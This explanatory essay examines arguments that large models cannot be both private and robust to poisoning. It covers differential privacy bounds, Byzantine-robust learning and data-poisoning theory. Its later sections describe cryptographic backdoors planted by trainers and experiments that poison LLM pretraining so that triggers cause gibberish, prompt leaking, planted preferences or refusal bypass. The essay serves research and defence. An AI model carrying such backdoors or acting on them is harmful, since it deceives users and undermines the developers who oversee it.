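The theorem about private averages (number 1 in the paper) concerns user-level privacy. *N* users each have a vector of *d* numbers, no longer than Δ, and a server wants to publish the average. For any (ε, δ)-differentially private method, there are vectors for which the expected squared error is at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta)\, d\,\Delta^2}{N^2 (\log 2d)^4},$$

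where σ(ε, δ) gets larger as the privacy requirement gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapted this from Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*.

The factor *d* comes from the noise that the server adds to protect privacy. One user can move the average by about Δ/*N*, and the server has to hide this movement. Because it doesn't know the direction in advance, it adds noise of about this size in each of the *d* directions. The noise has a total length of about √*d* Δ/*N*, and squaring this gives *d*Δ²/*N*². This method is called the Gaussian mechanism, and Kattis and Nikolov show that no private method can beat it by more than a constant factor if the server knows only that the vectors lie in a ball.

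El-Mhamdi and colleagues then reason that Δ should grow like √*d*, which makes the bound about *d*²/*N*², ignoring logarithmic factors. They conclude that accuracy requires *d* to be far below *N*, a condition that a model with a trillion parameters has no realistic chance of meeting.

Suppose there are a trillion parameters and a billion users, and Δ² = *d*. Then *d*²/*N*² is 10⁶. The printed bound divides this by the fourth power of the natural logarithm of 2*d*. The logarithm is about 28 and its fourth power about 640,000, so the bound is less than 2, times an unknown constant. The paper omits this factor, which raises the bound to about a million, again times an unknown constant. The omission is justified, because Kattis and Nikolov need the logarithms only for sets of vectors with more complicated shapes than a ball. For a ball, they have a separate result without logarithms, which holds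 when the error is less than a tenth of the radius.

So the squared error really is at least of order a million, which is small compared with the squared radius of 10¹². The error itself is about 1,000, or 0.1% of the radius, which is about the length of each user's vector. The theorem on poisoning gave almost the same figure for one poisoner in a thousand. Kattis and Nikolov point out that a server can ignore the data, always answer zero, and never be off by more than the radius. To do much better than that, *N* has to be far above √*d*, which is a million here, so a billion users is more than enough.

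The Gaussian mechanism gives a more exact figure, because its constants are known. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.0073 per parameter and a total length of about 7,300, which is still under 1% of the radius.

The server can also add less noise if users are similar and their vectors are known beforehand to lie near some public point, because it can then use the distance from that point as Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues go further and call learning from similar users "intuitively differentially private", since removing one of them would hardly change the model. But the definition of differential privacy covers every possible dataset, including one with a single very unusual user, so a server has to limit the length of vectors and add noise even if no such user appears.

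### When the average is small

El-Mhamdi and colleagues have a good reply to the comparison with the radius. As they pointed out earlier, the average gradient is far shorter than the individual ones near the end of training. In the example with a billion users, the average gradient had a length of about 32. Noise of 7,300 is 230 times that length, and even the lower bound of 1,000 is about 30 times.

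Their condition on *d* and *N* is about right by this standard. A billion users are only a sample of the people the model will serve. Even without privacy, the average of such a sample typically differs from the population's mean by about √(*d*/*N*), which is again 32. The error from privacy is of order *d*/*N*, so it is smaller than this sampling error only if *d* is smaller than *N*.

Training also takes many steps. To keep the same total ε over 10,000 steps, the server has to add about 100 times as much noise at each step, or 730,000 in the example. The noise at different steps is independent and partly cancels, so averaging over all the steps brings it back to about 7,300.

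The direction of the noise matters more. A poisoner aims her 1,001 in the direction that does the most harm, whereas privacy noise points in a random direction. Along any given direction, a single noise vector of length 7,300 typically extends only 0.0073. So if the server adds it to a true gradient of length 32, the model still moves about 32 in the right direction, but it also moves about 7,300 sideways. This sideways movement will ruin the model if the loss rises steeply in every direction, but if the loss is nearly flat in most directions, the model will behave much the same despite having very different parameters.

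Computing an average is the worst case in this respect. When each user's loss is the squared distance between the model and her vector, an error of a given size increases the overall loss by the same amount in every direction, so all of the noise reduces accuracy.

### Noise where it does no harm

Older theory predicted that private training would get worse as models grew. But when researchers privately fine-tuned large language models (trained them further on a small dataset for one task), larger models often did better. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain this by the number of directions in which the gradient is large.

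For each *k*, let $G_k$ be the greatest length that a gradient can still have after one removes the best choice of *k* directions. $G_0$ is then the greatest length of the full gradient. If a few directions matter and the rest hardly do, $G_k$ falls quickly. Li and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley, and that $G_k$ is at most $G_0 k^{-c}$ for some *c* above 1/2. With *n* records, ordinary private training then ends up above the lowest possible loss by at most about

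$$G_0 D \left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)},$$

where *D* is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The number of parameters does not appear.

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters is trained on a million records, with an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The older worst-case bound, which grows with √*d*, gives about 4.8 $G_0 D$. This guarantees nothing, because even the untrained model is at most $G_0 D$ above the minimum. With *c* = 1, the new bound gives about 0.0003 $G_0 D$, ignoring constants.

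In their proof, Li and colleagues divide the directions into groups, each about twice as large as the one before. The small groups contain little noise and the large groups have very faint gradients, so the sum stays bounded. Simply ignoring the noise in all but a few important directions might not work, because the noise pushes the parameters so far in the many unimportant directions, by an amount that grows with √*d*, that even a faint gradient there could add up.

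They then looked for this pattern in a real model. They fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, with over 60,000 examples and an ε of 8. Its accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They recorded 2,000 gradients during training and found the directions that accounted for most of their length. When they trained the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 100 directions but still adding noise to all 7 million parameters, it did as well as before.

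This is good evidence against treating the parameter count as the dimension that matters. The model had over 100 times as many parameters as training examples and lost only two percentage points. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't confirm the theorem. A language model's loss is not convex. The strength of the gradients fell only as about *k*⁻⁰·⁶ across successive directions, and the theorem limits their combined strength in all directions outside the top *k*. If that rate held for all 2,000 gradients, about a fifth of their squared length would lie outside the top 100. Some of this would be random variation from small batches, which the theorem leaves out. The 100 directions seem to have been enough for the task even though the gradients weakened more slowly than the theorem assumes.

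El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that private fine-tuning protects the film reviews but none of the text from which the model first learned the language. That text contains most users' data, and a model may need far more than 100 directions to learn it. Li and colleagues note that image classifiers of a similar size lose much more accuracy when researchers train them privately from scratch. Language models trained privately from the start, such as Google's VaultGemma, are therefore a better test of the EPFL claim.

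El-Mhamdi and colleagues also play down an earlier private language model, which had 1.35 million parameters and was trained on data from 763,430 users. They say it was too small to memorize its data and that its users, all Reddit commenters, were fairly alike. Both points are reasonable, but the model had nearly twice as many parameters as users, so it too breaks the rule that *d* must be far below *N*.

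### A server that nobody trusts

Many papers describe federated learning as privacy-preserving because it leaves the data with the participants and collects only gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this "an extremely damaging misconception". A gradient can reveal the data it was computed from. In linear regression, where the model multiplies an input *y* by its parameters θ to predict a number *z*, the gradient for one example is 2(θ·*y* − *z*)*y*. This is the input times a number, so anyone who sees the gradient knows the input up to its scale. Allouah and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct training examples from gradients in more complicated models.

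Cryptography can hide each gradient and show the server only the sum. But the finished model is supposed to be as good as one trained in one place, so it can memorize just as much of its training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that developers had cited privacy to justify federated systems for detecting COVID-19 that had no differential privacy.

Participants who don't trust the server can add noise before they send anything, as the phones did in the diabetes survey. This causes far more error than letting the server add noise once. In the running example, if each of a billion users adds enough noise to hide her own vector, much of the noise cancels in the average, but the error is still about 230 million, compared with a radius of a million. With this method, *N* does have to be far larger than *d*. The EPFL condition therefore fits federated learning with a distrusted server much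 better than it fits a company that already holds everyone's data.

Allouah and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the impossibility paper, study what happens if some participants are poisoners as well. They consider *n* participants with *m* records each, of whom up to *f* may send anything. The server follows the rules but is curious, and the guarantee protects single records. They prove that, leaving out logarithms, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

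$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right],$$

where *G* measures how far honest participants' gradients differ. The term with *d* is the cost of privacy and the term with *G* is the cost of resisting poisoners. The one in between is an extra cost of having both, and it is why the authors speak of a trilemma between privacy, robustness and utility.

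The extra loss of accuracy arises because a robust method must give a good answer whichever *n* − *f* participants are honest. In the proof, *f* participants hold only −1s and all but one of the others hold only +1s. An accurate answer would then reveal the remaining participant's average too precisely to preserve privacy.

For large models, this extra loss of accuracy hardly matters. It is smaller than the loss from privacy by a factor of *d*/*f*, which is 100,000 for a million parameters and ten poisoners. But this depends on how the server combines the reports. Privacy noise adds a little variance in every direction, which adds up to a lot in total. With the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median, the known guarantees get worse by a factor of *d*, so the extra loss could be *f* times the loss from privacy.

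Allouah and colleagues avoid this with a rule called SMEA. The server averages the set of *n* − *f* reports whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. This is the same measure of variance that made filtering work in robust statistics. But the server has to check every subset of that size, and with ten poisoners among 100 participants there are about 17 trillion. Faster filters exist, but they require some prior knowledge of the honest data.

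The lower bound also holds only for a narrow range of ε. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, the proof requires an ε below about 0.006, hundreds of times stricter than the values mentioned above. According to the paper, a different proof would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker bound. The paper's matching algorithm works for ordinary values of ε, as long as the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction.

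Members of the group had been more pessimistic in 2021, when they conjectured that combining privacy with Byzantine resilience was impractical because batch sizes would have to grow with the model's dimension. Allouah and colleagues trace that conjecture to the condition behind Krum, which later work had found stricter than necessary.

Allouah and colleagues cite recent results showing that if participants trust the server, privacy and robustness help each other instead of conflicting, because both require that no single person can move the result much. The server can shorten every vector to length Δ, take the average and add noise. The shortening step makes both guarantees possible. In the running example, poisoners can shift the average by at most 2,000, and the noise adds about 7,300. Most chatbot developers are in this position because they collect the text themselves. For them, the trilemma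 adds no error beyond what privacy and robustness each cause separately.

### Secrets in other people's data

All of these theorems assume that a person's secrets are in that person's own data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that this is often false. A careless employee can leak a company's plans, and rumours about a celebrity can spread through thousands of accounts. Medical data reveal things about relatives, because many illnesses are contagious or hereditary. Police identified the "Golden State Killer" through DNA evidence even though the database held no record of his own DNA, so removing his data could not have protected him.

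The arithmetic is the same as for the five emails. If user-level ε is 0.1 and thirty people have written about someone's illness, the guarantee for their combined data has an ε of 3.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want researchers to treat privacy as a collective problem and point to a proposal called correlated differential privacy. It sets the noise according to how much the result could change if one person's record and the records that depend on it all changed. But to hide a fact that 100 users' data reveal, the server would have to mask changes in 100 vectors, and the noise in the running example would rise from 7,300 to 730,000, which is most of the radius. The server would also have to know whose data are connected, and nobody has a list of those connections for emails and social media posts.

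Differential privacy guarantees only that a person loses little by letting a server use her data. This is still useful because she can take part in a medical study without much added risk. A collective definition of privacy would have to rule out some findings that people want. For example, a study showing that a disease is hereditary reveals something about every patient's children, and no amount of noise can hide that without also hiding the result.

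## Do theorems about averages apply to large models?

The lower bounds in the last two sections concern lists of vectors, not language models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect the two with a textbook example, two equivalence theorems and some observations about how developers train models. Most of these links hold only under conditions that large models don't meet. One part of the argument needs no such conditions. If a developer can't tell an honest minority from a group of poisoners, no training method can be right in both cases. The size of the error in the theorems does not carry over easily to large models, because it comes from vectors whose length grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

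### The least-squares example

Averaging users' vectors is a learning problem in which the loss is the squared distance to each user's vector. The lower bounds for averaging therefore rule out any algorithm that learns securely and accurately in every case.

These theorems limit general-purpose algorithms, not each particular model. For comparison, no lossless compression program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Such programs still shorten most documents, because writing is repetitive. Similarly, a training method could fail on some list of vectors and work well on English text.

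El-Mhamdi and colleagues conceded in a footnote that specific models may escape the theorems. The revision omits this footnote, and one of its headings describes training a large model as "unlikely to be easier than mean estimation".

There are at least two reasons to expect transformers to differ from the least-squares example. In the example, only the size of a parameter shift matters, but a large shift in a transformer's parameters may barely change its behaviour, as with privacy noise. The example also allows any vector as a gradient, while a language model's gradients have to come from some piece of text.

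El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that training consists of repeatedly computing averages, so it can't be secure if the averages aren't. This argument is more persuasive for poisoning than for privacy, because privacy noise partly cancels over many steps, while a poisoner can push in the same direction at every step.

### Averages of what people write

A language model estimates averages, though not of parameter vectors. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its training loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a third of the people who write "the greatest of all time tennis player is" continue with "Roger Federer", the ideal model assigns that continuation a probability of one third.

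These averages are much easier to protect, because a frequency lies between 0 and 1 however many parameters the model has. Suppose 1,000 people complete the sentence once each, and one of them is a poisoner. If 999 write Federer and one writes Nadal, the share of honest people who wrote Nadal is 0 if the poisoner wrote Nadal, and 1/999 if the poisoner wrote Federer. Any estimate must be off by at least 0.05 percentage points in one of the two cases, but an error of that size is too small to matter much.

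However, most sentences are rare. If only 20 honest people have ever written about some small company, a poisoner with 20 accounts supplies half of what a model of any size learns about it, even if those accounts are a tiny share of all users. The theorem on poisoning therefore gives good reason to worry about topics with few honest authors, but little reason to think that a few poisoners will ruin a whole language model. Real models also apply what they learn from one sentence to similar ones, which could dilute the poison or spread it, and theorems about averages don't show which will happen.

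### Learning without a server

El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapted their poisoning theorem from *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), a paper on decentralized learning, and they also rely on its main result. In the paper's setting, *n* machines, or nodes, learn together without a central server. Up to *f* nodes are Byzantine, messages can arrive late, and each node's data may come from a different distribution. The losses don't have to be convex, so the setting allows for neural networks. The paper assumes that losses are never negative, that the noise in the gradients has bounded variance, that the nodes are given an upper bound on the initial loss, and that gradients change gradually as the parameters change.

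The authors prove that two problems are equivalent:

- In averaging agreement, each node starts with a vector. The honest nodes must end up with nearly the same vector, and their average may move by at most *C* times the largest distance between any two of their starting vectors.
- In collaborative learning, the honest nodes must end up with nearly the same parameters, and the gradient of their average loss there may have a length of at most about *CK*. Here *K* is the largest distance between two honest nodes' gradients at the same parameters.

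Nodes can use an averaging method to learn by running it on their gradients at each step, updating their parameters, and then running it again on the parameters to keep the models from drifting apart. Conversely, a learning method can serve as an averaging method if each node's loss is the squared distance to its own vector.

The impossibility argument depends on the second direction, which only repeats the least-squares example. The equivalence therefore adds nothing to the case that neural networks are impossible to secure. The first direction covers neural networks that meet the assumptions, and it is encouraging because it turns any robust way of averaging into a robust way of training. If one node in a thousand is Byzantine and messages can be late, no method can achieve a *C* below about 0.002. The paper's method of averaging the most tightly clustered vectors achieves about 0.003,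 so the final gradient would be at most 0.3% of *K*.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. *K* is the largest disagreement at any parameters, including ones that training never reaches, and for a neural network it could be enormous. A short gradient also doesn't guarantee an accurate model, since training can stall at a bad one. And finding the most tightly clustered vectors takes time that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. In tests on ResNet image classifiers, a common design, protecting against a single Byzantine node slowed training by a factor of up to 1.7 when nodes had similar data, and by almost three times that factor when they did not. Training slowed much more for smaller models.

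### From false gradients to false data

The theorems assume a poisoner can report any vector, but someone who poisons a chatbot can only publish text. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some settings this restriction doesn't help the defender.

They study personalized learning, in which each user has her own model and a shared model is pulled towards all of them. Suppose the models have a single parameter, and three honest users have so much data that their own models stay at 1, 2 and 3. If the pull grows in proportion to distance, the shared model settles at their average, 2. An attacker who wants it to be 5 could send false gradients that cancel the honest ones at 5. To do the same with data, she works backwards:

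1. She calculates which personal model would exert the pull she needs. Here it is 14, because the average of 1, 2, 3 and 14 is 5.
2. She makes up questions at random and answers them as a model with parameter 14 would.
3. She submits enough of these answers that the system learns 14 as her personal model, which moves the shared model to 5.

The proof needs the losses to be convex, so that a point where all the pulls cancel is also where training ends up. It also needs a dataset large enough to determine a single set of parameters. The authors prove this for linear regression and for logistic regression, its counterpart for yes-or-no answers. The proof fails for neural networks because swapping two neurons, along with their connections, gives different parameters that compute the same function. The authors say their theory still covers a network in which only the last layer is trained, if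 the attacker can find inputs that produce any internal representation she wants. They report a successful attack of this kind on an image classifier.

Even where the theorem applies, the attack may need an impractical amount of data. In linear regression, a single false data point is enough for the attack, but its input grows in proportion to the number of users *N* and its label grows with *N*², so a simple check for outliers would catch it. If the attacker uses inputs of ordinary size, she needs on the order of *N*² of them. With a billion users, that is 10^18 inputs, a thousand times the number of words those users type in a decade.

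The attack works well with few users. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested it with ten honest users, who each had 6,000 images of handwritten digits, and an attacker who wanted every 0 labelled as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. The attacker needed only 2,000 false images when the pull of a personal model grew with distance. When the researchers limited the strength of each user's pull, the corresponding gradient attack failed.

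The lower bound does not depend on this equivalence. In its proof, the poisoners behave exactly as honest users with different views would, which anyone can do by writing text. A developer who can't tell whether the data came from poisoners or from such users trains the same model in both cases, whether it is a transformer or a linear regression. The damage depends on how differently the ideal models for the two cases would behave.

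El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the equivalence covers only "a restricted setting". Research on the case it leaves out continues, and *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) also studies how to find data that yield a chosen malicious gradient.

### Whether defences against gradients are excessive

If poisoners can only supply false data, a defence against arbitrary gradients might sacrifice accuracy for nothing. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove that it doesn't for a broad class of problems. Their central assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

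$$\lVert\nabla Q(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,\bigl(Q(\theta) - Q^*\bigr),$$

where *Q* is the honest participants' average loss and *Q*\* is its lowest value. The inequality means that training can come to rest only where the loss is lowest. Some losses that are not convex satisfy it, but nobody has shown that the loss of a large language model does.

With *f* of *n* participants poisoned, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

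$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

in the worst case, where ζ² is the variance of the honest participants' gradients. This is true even if the poisoners run the training program faithfully on false data. The authors then show that momentum combined with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter, achieves an error of the same order against arbitrary gradients. So in this class of problems the stronger defence costs at most a constant factor in final accuracy. It may take longer to get there, because the bounds on training time match only when the loss curves about equally in all directions.

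The lower bound again comes from averaging. The proof uses a one-parameter model, a squared loss, and two groups of participants whose data are at two different points.

Chatbot developers usually train on one large collection of pages rather than on data from separate participants, a case Farhadkhani and colleagues also cover. If *b* of *m* examples are false, the unavoidable error is of order (*b*/*m*)σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients of single examples. As in the theorems on poisoned averages, this variance is a total over all directions, so a trillion small variations can add up to an alarming figure even when no single direction varies much.

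### The poison of dimensionality

None of these results proves that larger models are easier to poison. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, tries to prove this for linear and logistic regression. He considers *H* honest examples, *P* poisoned ones and *D* parameters, and a server that defends itself with either of two standard rules. One shortens long gradients before averaging, and the other takes the geometric median. If

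$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

and there is enough honest data, the poisoners can almost always choose their examples so that any model they like becomes a resting point of the training process.

A single poisoned example can cancel a hundred honest ones because the gradients of honest examples point in random directions. In high dimension, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, so each honest example contributes little. After being shortened to length 1, an honest gradient contributes at most about $12/\sqrt{D}$ on average, where $D$ is the number of parameters. With 1.69 million parameters that is 0.009, so a hundred honest examples together contribute at most about 0.9, while one poisoned example can contribute 1 in the opposite direction.

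The attack is also hard to spot. For linear regression with the geometric median, the poisoners can draw ordinary-looking inputs and give them the labels their target model would produce. Hoang concludes that if the server wrongly trusts one example in a hundred, a linear model should have no more than 1.7 million parameters.

There are several reasons not to apply this number to chatbots. The proof requires at least 6,272 *D* ln *D* honest examples, where *D* is the number of parameters. For 1.69 million parameters, that is about 150 billion examples. A variant of the theorem handles smaller datasets but sets a separate minimum for the number of poisoned examples. With a trillion parameters and 10^15 honest examples, the poisoners would need about 120 billion examples, which is only one in 8,000 but still a great deal of text. The theorem also shows only that training would stay at the poisoners'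 model once it got there, not that it would get there.

More fundamentally, the theorem covers only two defences, unlike the lower bound on poisoned averages, which covers every possible defence. In Hoang's simplest case, linear regression without noise, the true model fits every honest example exactly, and no other model can fit nearly as many if the honest examples clearly outnumber the rest. A server with unlimited computing power could therefore find the true model by looking for the one that fits the most examples. The two defences fail to use information that the examples contain. Hoang lists as an open question whether other defences share this weakness.

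Hoang's experiments suggest that some do. He trained linear models with two further rules, the trimmed mean and the median of each parameter, on 5,000 honest examples. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned reports were enough to do serious damage. Under attack, models of moderate size did better than both smaller and larger ones, and the best size shrank as the number of poisoned reports grew. He found the same pattern with images of digits and clothes. However, the attackers in these tests sent false gradients directly. Hoang proves that, in plain linear and logistic regression, for any gradient there is a data point that would produce it, but he did not construct images that would produce the gradients used in the image tests.

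As Hoang says, the theorem does not apply to neural networks. He argues informally that something similar should happen to them, but he expects it at larger sizes because their gradients do not point evenly in all directions. The private training experiment on film reviews supports him on this point, because 100 directions out of 7 million were enough for that task.

Hoang also conjectures that a server can train larger models before poisoning becomes a danger if it groups data by author. If each author supplies a million examples and one author in a thousand is a poisoner, the danger would start at around a trillion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is about the size of the largest language models, but the conjecture assumes that honest authors agree with one another.

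### Whether accuracy requires memorization

The remaining steps in the argument are empirical, beginning with the premise that an accurate model has to memorize its training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support this premise with two theoretical papers. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorization helps when data contain many different rare cases. Suppose 5% of the questions people ask a model concern things that appeared exactly once in its training data. A model that retains nothing from single examples has to guess at these, however well it handles the other 95%. In 2021, Gavin Brown and colleagues went further by constructing prediction problems in which any model close to the best possible accuracy must store most of the information contained in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

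Feldman's result concerns the last few percentage points of accuracy, and the number of points depends on how much of the data is rare. Brown and colleagues show that problems of their kind exist, but not that ordinary language is one of them. Neither result shows that a model must memorize private facts in particular. A chatbot has to remember the capital of a small country, which it may have seen only a few times, but few users would miss a stranger's phone number. However, a training program has no simple way to tell these two kinds of fact apart.

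Memorization can also weaken the argument about poisoning. If a model fits every honest example perfectly, the gradient of each is zero, so honest users no longer disagree about the parameters and the lower bound on poisoning becomes weak near that point. The bound needs examples that no model can fit at once, such as the same sentence completed with the names of three different tennis players. The poisoning argument is therefore strongest for sentences that people complete differently, while the privacy argument is strongest for facts that appear once.

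### How developers train models now

In 2022, when it was natural to assume that models would keep growing, researchers at DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion because they had trained it on over four times as much text. Developers have since put much of their effort into data. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, fewer than the 1.6 trillion that El-Mhamdi and colleagues list for early 2021. It uses only about 32 billion of them to process each word.

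Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly as much text as El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate is in all the world's books, and about a hundredth of what they estimate a billion people type in a decade. Developers can't legally or practically obtain every book, so they may still need the web, but they haven't needed everyone's private messages.

Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their data, so a precise comparison is impossible. The main changes since PaLM are nonetheless clear, and each affects the argument differently:

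- Developers filter web text heavily and remove duplicates. This reduces spam and memorization, but a well-written false page can pass a quality filter.
- They license data. OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 with the publisher News Corp and with the discussion site Reddit. The first supplies edited text from a known source, but the second supplies posts by users, so a licence doesn't make data trustworthy.
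- They use models to write or rephrase training text. This reduces the share that comes directly from strangers, though the new text can repeat errors that the first model learned.
- They add a later training stage, in which people rate answers or a program checks solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. A checked solution doesn't depend on what the average user believes.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that further training on smaller, more reliable datasets seems to reduce harm, but object that it guarantees little, since a model may behave well in most situations and badly when someone prompts it in an unexpected way. That is a fair objection to any claim that such training guarantees safety, but it doesn't support the premise that high accuracy requires unfiltered data from users. That premise looks considerably weaker for language models than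 it did in 2022.

The premise is still strong for recommendation systems. A platform needs records of what people watch to predict what they will watch next, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that there is no substitute. Fake accounts can produce millions of these records, and developers cannot check whether a "like" is correct at any later stage of training.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

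One theorem that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite applies directly to trained models, without relying on results about averages. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but the trainer can get any answer he wants by slightly changing an input. The construction relies on cryptography, so finding an input that triggers the backdoor without the trainer's secret would take an infeasible amount of guessing, as would forging a digital signature without the secret key.

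This general result assumes the inspector can only query the model. The researchers also proved that a backdoor can go undetected by an inspector who sees all the parameters, but only for certain simple kinds of model.

The theorem involves no trade-off between accuracy and security, since the backdoored model is as accurate as a clean one. The attack also works whether or not users disagree. But the theorem doesn't show whether an honest developer can protect her model from poisoners. It should worry people who use a model that someone else trained, because testing the finished model can't prove that it is clean. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a content filter whose trainer secretly lets an ally's posts through. They conclude that many parties should train such models together in a way that outsiders can verify. Users would then no longer have to trust one company, but the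 training would have to withstand Byzantine participants.

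## Experiments that poison training data

Researchers measure what a poisoner can do by adding false documents to a training set, training a language model on it, and comparing the result with a model trained on clean text. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor activated by a particular string of characters, called the trigger. Unlike the malicious trainer in the previous section, the poisoner only supplies text.

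### 250 documents

The UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in London ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of them on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that the Chinchilla research recommended, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest.

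The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. A standard measure of how unpredictable the output is rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text visibly garbled. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

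At a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, larger models are trained on more text, so the effects of model size and amount of text could cancel out and go unnoticed. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. The same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect each time.

They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% of the data or 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many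 poisoned ones the attack needed.

### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

If an attack needed a fixed share of the training data, developers would become safer as their datasets grew, because the attacker would have to publish more documents. In the experiment, 0.0035% of the data was enough for the smallest model. The same share would be about 5,400 documents for the largest model, and about 320,000 for a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 was. But if 250 documents are enough whatever the dataset's size, a larger dataset gives no protection, and it gives the attacker more places to publish. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at 15.5 trillion tokens, which is 60 times the largest amount used in the experiment.

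A likely reason for the fixed number is that clean text never contains the trigger. Poisoners may be a tiny minority of all authors, but they write all the text that teaches the model what follows the trigger, however much other text there is. The small company with 20 honest authors in the previous section was a mild case of the same problem, since no honest author uses the trigger.

One would then expect honest text to dilute poison about things that people do write about. An experiment on rival companies gives a way to check. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models prefer one competitor to another, such as Boeing to Airbus, without any trigger. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and read about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers measured how often a model gave a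 higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. They reported the poison as a share of the training text, but one can convert the shares into amounts:

| Parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
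| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model was trained on 11 times as much clean text, yet a similar amount of poison shifted it about as far. So here too, the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the training data, even though the clean text presumably mentioned these companies. Perhaps ordinary text rarely compares them directly. However, the models were small, and the poison consisted of 40 short questions and answers that closely resembled the test questions and were repeated many times.

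### What later training removes

After this first stage, called pretraining, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations and then training on people's preferences between answers before it is released, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive this later training. They also point out that gibberish is a narrow goal and that more complex behaviours may need more poison.

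An earlier experiment did include the later stages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. They planted four behaviours separately and then trained the models as chatbots on clean data:

- Gibberish after a trigger survived. Some models produced it for every triggered prompt, and the attack still worked with 0.001% poison.
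- Leaking the prompt after a trigger survived. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models did under a handcrafted attack.
- A preference for one product, or for a false fact such as California being larger than Texas, survived. It needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked.
- Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger did not survive. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but no more unsafe than those of clean models.

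Measured in poisoned tokens, the 2024 and 2025 results on gibberish agree fairly well. In the 2024 experiment, the attack became clearly effective somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. In the 2025 experiment, 168,000 were too few and 420,000 were enough. The results on harmful requests look contradictory, but Souly and colleagues added the poison for those tests during fine-tuning, so no clean safety training came after it.

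Results differ on how well planted preferences survive fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean conversations removed much of the bias. With 0.1% poison, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in their smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest. When the poison had no labels marking it as question and answer, no bias remained in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues had found a consistent bias after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of poison per topic, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

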